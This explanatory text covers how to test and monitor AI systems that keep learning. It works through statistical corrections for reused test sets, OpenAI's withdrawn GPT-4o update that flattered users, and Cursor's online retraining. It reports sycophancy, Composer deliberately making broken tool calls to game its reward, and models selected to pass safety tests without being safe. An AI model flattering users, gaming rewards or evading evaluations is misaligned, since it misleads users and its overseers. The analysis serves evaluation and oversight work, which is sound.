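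In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who deliberately exploits a reused test set. Four of the six researchers worked at the FDA. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. Ordinary testing, with a 10 per cent chance of error each time, approved at least one worse model in 75 per cent of the runs. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02, while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

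Their first correction is to tell the developer only whether a candidate passed, since exact scores reveal much more about the test set. The next candidate can then depend on the earlier results in only a limited number of ways. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second ones (after a pass or a fail), four possible third ones, and so on. Over T tests, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1

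possible candidates. The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a wrong approval at 10 per cent is to divide that 10 per cent equally among them. With 15 tests there are 32,767 possibilities, so each candidate would have to pass at a significance level of about 0.000003. Many good updates would fail.

The other corrections make the test less severe while keeping the 10 per cent limit. When a candidate passes, its share of the error budget moves to later candidates. The calculation can also allow for the similarity between successive versions, because two nearly identical models are likely to pass or fail together. The developer can also specify in advance how it would retrain the model if it ignored the test results. The closer its actual candidates stay to that plan, the smaller the penalty for reusing the data.

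In a second simulation, a developer with 800 test cases proposed up to 15 updates, most of them real improvements. Dividing the budget equally led to about two approvals. Recycling the budget raised the number of approvals to 4.5, allowing for similarity raised it to 5, and the written plan raised it to 5.5. The final AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with equal division. On real intensive care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure half an hour ahead, the methods ranked in the same order but differed less.

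A maker that follows these rules can't learn from the test why a version failed, for example whether it missed melanomas on dark skin or raised too many false alarms, so it needs a separate set of patients for finding faults. The rules also work better for products that are updated less often. Fifteen tests would last the mole tool's maker more than a year, but a company that releases a new version every five hours would use them up in about three days. Such a company usually has far more users and can collect new test cases instead.

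### An update that passed its tests

Statistical corrections don't help if the tests do not measure the behaviour that changes. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

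OpenAI had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

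The update went through most of the routine described above. OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, checked for dangerous answers, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a few users for comparison with the old version. The automated test results were good, and trial users seemed to like the new model. Some of the staff felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI chose to release the model on the favourable results despite the testers' unease.

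The small trial was a weaker check than it appeared because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used to train the update. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased, so the result could not show whether the model had gone too far in pleasing them.

OpenAI found the problem fairly quickly through monitoring. It finished the release on Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial figures looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions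 earlier.

OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4o separately and released it as a single update, so the model was not learning continually. Testers had time to talk to it first, and some noticed that something was wrong, which was the only warning OpenAI had before the release. A system that updates itself every few hours would leave little time for such testing.

### Cursor's retraining on live feedback

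Cursor goes through the cycle much faster. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

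0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The model therefore learns to keep quiet when it is unlikely to be useful. The method needs data from the current version of the model, because the calculation estimates how to improve the model that produced the suggestions. This is why Cursor releases versions so often. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

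The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they did not want.

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, improved less. In a comparison on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and answers arrived 10.3 per cent faster. The researchers give no margins of error. Cursor still advertises that it releases an improved checkpoint several times a day.

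Cursor's model Composer had learned to make broken tool calls on purpose, and Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such behavior more likely but also easier to catch, because users who are trying to finish a task will complain, whereas cheating on a benchmark only raises the model's score.

That argument depends on users noticing the fault. Cursor found the fall in Composer's edits through its own monitoring, and the people in OpenAI's trial liked a model that flattered them. Faults are easier to notice in coding because a program that does not run is obviously wrong. But an edit with a security flaw may stay in the code for months and count as a success the whole time.

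Before each release, Cursor checks that the candidate is not significantly worse than the checkpoint before it. If that is the only comparison, it has the weakness that Feng, Emerson and Simon found. Suppose each checkpoint lost a tenth of a percentage point on some measure of security, too little for an ordinary test to detect. At one checkpoint every five hours, the loss would reach ten points in three weeks. Nothing in Cursor's accounts suggests that this has happened, and comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would be an easy way to rule it out.

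### Proposals for general-purpose models

A mole tool has two main measures of performance, and a coding model has perhaps a dozen, but a general-purpose assistant has so many possible uses that no fixed list of tests covers them. Barez suggests several ways to supervise such a system as it learns, though as of January 2026 he considered none of them fully developed.

One way to check updates is to limit how far a system drifts from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically start a full re-evaluation once it passes the limit. Separate limits for different behaviours make more sense than a single one, with a loose limit for programming and a tight one for refusals, because a coding assistant that learns a new programming language should change its answers about that language a great deal.

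Researchers have tried related methods during training, with mixed results. In experiments by Bach and colleagues, a penalty on divergence hardly protected refusals, but the same measure could still work as an alarm if the developer also calculated it on harmful requests. More troubling, Peng and colleagues found that refusals collapse suddenly at a certain distance. The limit has to be below that distance, which a developer could find only by changing copies of its own model until their refusals collapse.

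Automatic re-testing has been tried in practice more than the other proposals, because Cursor tests every Composer checkpoint. However, Cursor tests mainly for losses of quality in one kind of work. Re-testing is also impractical for systems that learn separately for each user. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose forecasting monitors for those systems.

Continuous certification would replace a single approval with permanent supervision, in which a regulator could see how the model was behaving at any time. Auditors would need continuing access to the training data, the update process and the current weights. No company in these cases gave outsiders comparable access. OpenAI and Cursor did their own monitoring and published their accounts afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that Vokinger and colleagues had already argued for a similar approach in medicine, with monitoring after approval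 and standard tests while a device learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues also propose adapting the channels doctors use to report the side effects of drugs. Such reports could reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after someone has encountered them.

The most ambitious proposal is to examine the model's internal workings. Researchers try to identify features, which are patterns of activity inside a neural network that correspond to some concept or behaviour. If they knew which features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after every update that those features still existed and still affected the answer. Barez argues that checking, say, 50 features would take much less work than sampling the endless variety of possible requests, so a developer could do it after every batch of updates. It might also give an earlier warning, since a mechanism could weaken considerably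 before the model failed any behavioural test.

Barez acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet. Current methods describe a network with fixed weights, and researchers would need ways to recognise the same feature after millions of small changes. Even with those tools, checking the features that produce a refusal might not be enough. Knoche worried that learning might change what a model classifies as harmful, in which case those features could survive every update intact while fewer and fewer harmful requests activated them. The check would also have to include the features that recognise harm, and a developer would still need to confirm the result with real requests.

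### When the system learns from its tests

Frequent testing gives a system more chances to learn from the tests, and Barez warns that it may then learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. In the simplest case, this happens by accident when a developer runs its safety tests through the service that customers use, the service records the conversations, and the next update trains on them. The developer can prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off and deleting the copy's records.

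Selection is harder to prevent. Suppose a company produces 20 candidates a week, gives each the same 500 harmful requests, and releases the one that refuses the most. If every candidate's true refusal rate is 95 per cent and their errors are independent, the best will score about 97 per cent by luck. The following week's candidates start from that winner. No model has trained on a test question, yet over many weeks the company keeps choosing versions that suit those 500 requests. The simulated developer in the study by Feng, Pennello and colleagues went wrong in this way, even though it learned only whether each change had passed.

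Their remedies partly carry over. The company can keep a second set of requests that the people designing updates never see, report only a pass or a fail from it, and replace it regularly. It should also watch for a growing gap between test results and behaviour in ordinary use, which would suggest the tests have lost their value. Checks on internal features need the same protection. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping its refusal features, the model could keep them and still stop refusing.

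### Undoing an update

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o's earlier version and lose only the intended improvements. Rolling back a system that learns continually can discard more. Suppose the mole tool learned a bad lesson in March, and its maker discovered it in June. Going back to February's checkpoint removes the lesson, but it may also undo an April update that stopped the tool from missing melanomas photographed with a new camera.

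With a complete log, the maker can return to February, leave out the data that caused the problem and train again on the rest. This produces an untried version, which has to go through testing and gradual release. In the meantime, the maker has to choose between two faulty versions or stop the tool from scoring some kinds of photograph. Retraining also helps only if the maker has found the cause. If Cursor had restored an older Composer without changing the reward, the model would probably have learned the same tricks again.

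Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the weights does not fully roll back a system that also stores what it learns elsewhere. An assistant may write notes about its users while it is behaving badly, and those notes remain after the company restores the old weights. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A full rollback would also have to return the notes to the same date as the weights, and users would lose whatever they had told the assistant since.

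Checking updates takes much more work when each customer's copy learns separately. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* observes that ethical discussion of adaptive medical systems has mostly concerned the "update problem", which is whether regulators should authorise only the version they reviewed or let it keep learning. When copies learn separately, the system also performs differently for patients at different hospitals at the same moment.

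Gradual release no longer works when each copy has its own update, because there is no common version to try on a few users first. Each customer is the first to use their copy's update. Testing each copy also produces many false alarms. If engineers run a daily test on 10,000 copies and it wrongly fails 1 per cent of healthy ones, they will have about 100 false alarms to investigate every day, mixed in with the real failures. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real failures.

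Operators can store each copy's history in far less space if the copy keeps the shared weights fixed and learns only in a small additional set. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 30 daily checkpoints for each of 10,000 copies would fill 4.2 million gigabytes. If each copy's additional set is 50 megabytes, the same history needs about 15,000 gigabytes. An operator can then undo a copy's learning by removing the additional set, which leaves the shared model that evaluators tested. The additional weights can still change a copy's behaviour a great deal, and this design does not make it any easier to tell which copies need restoring.
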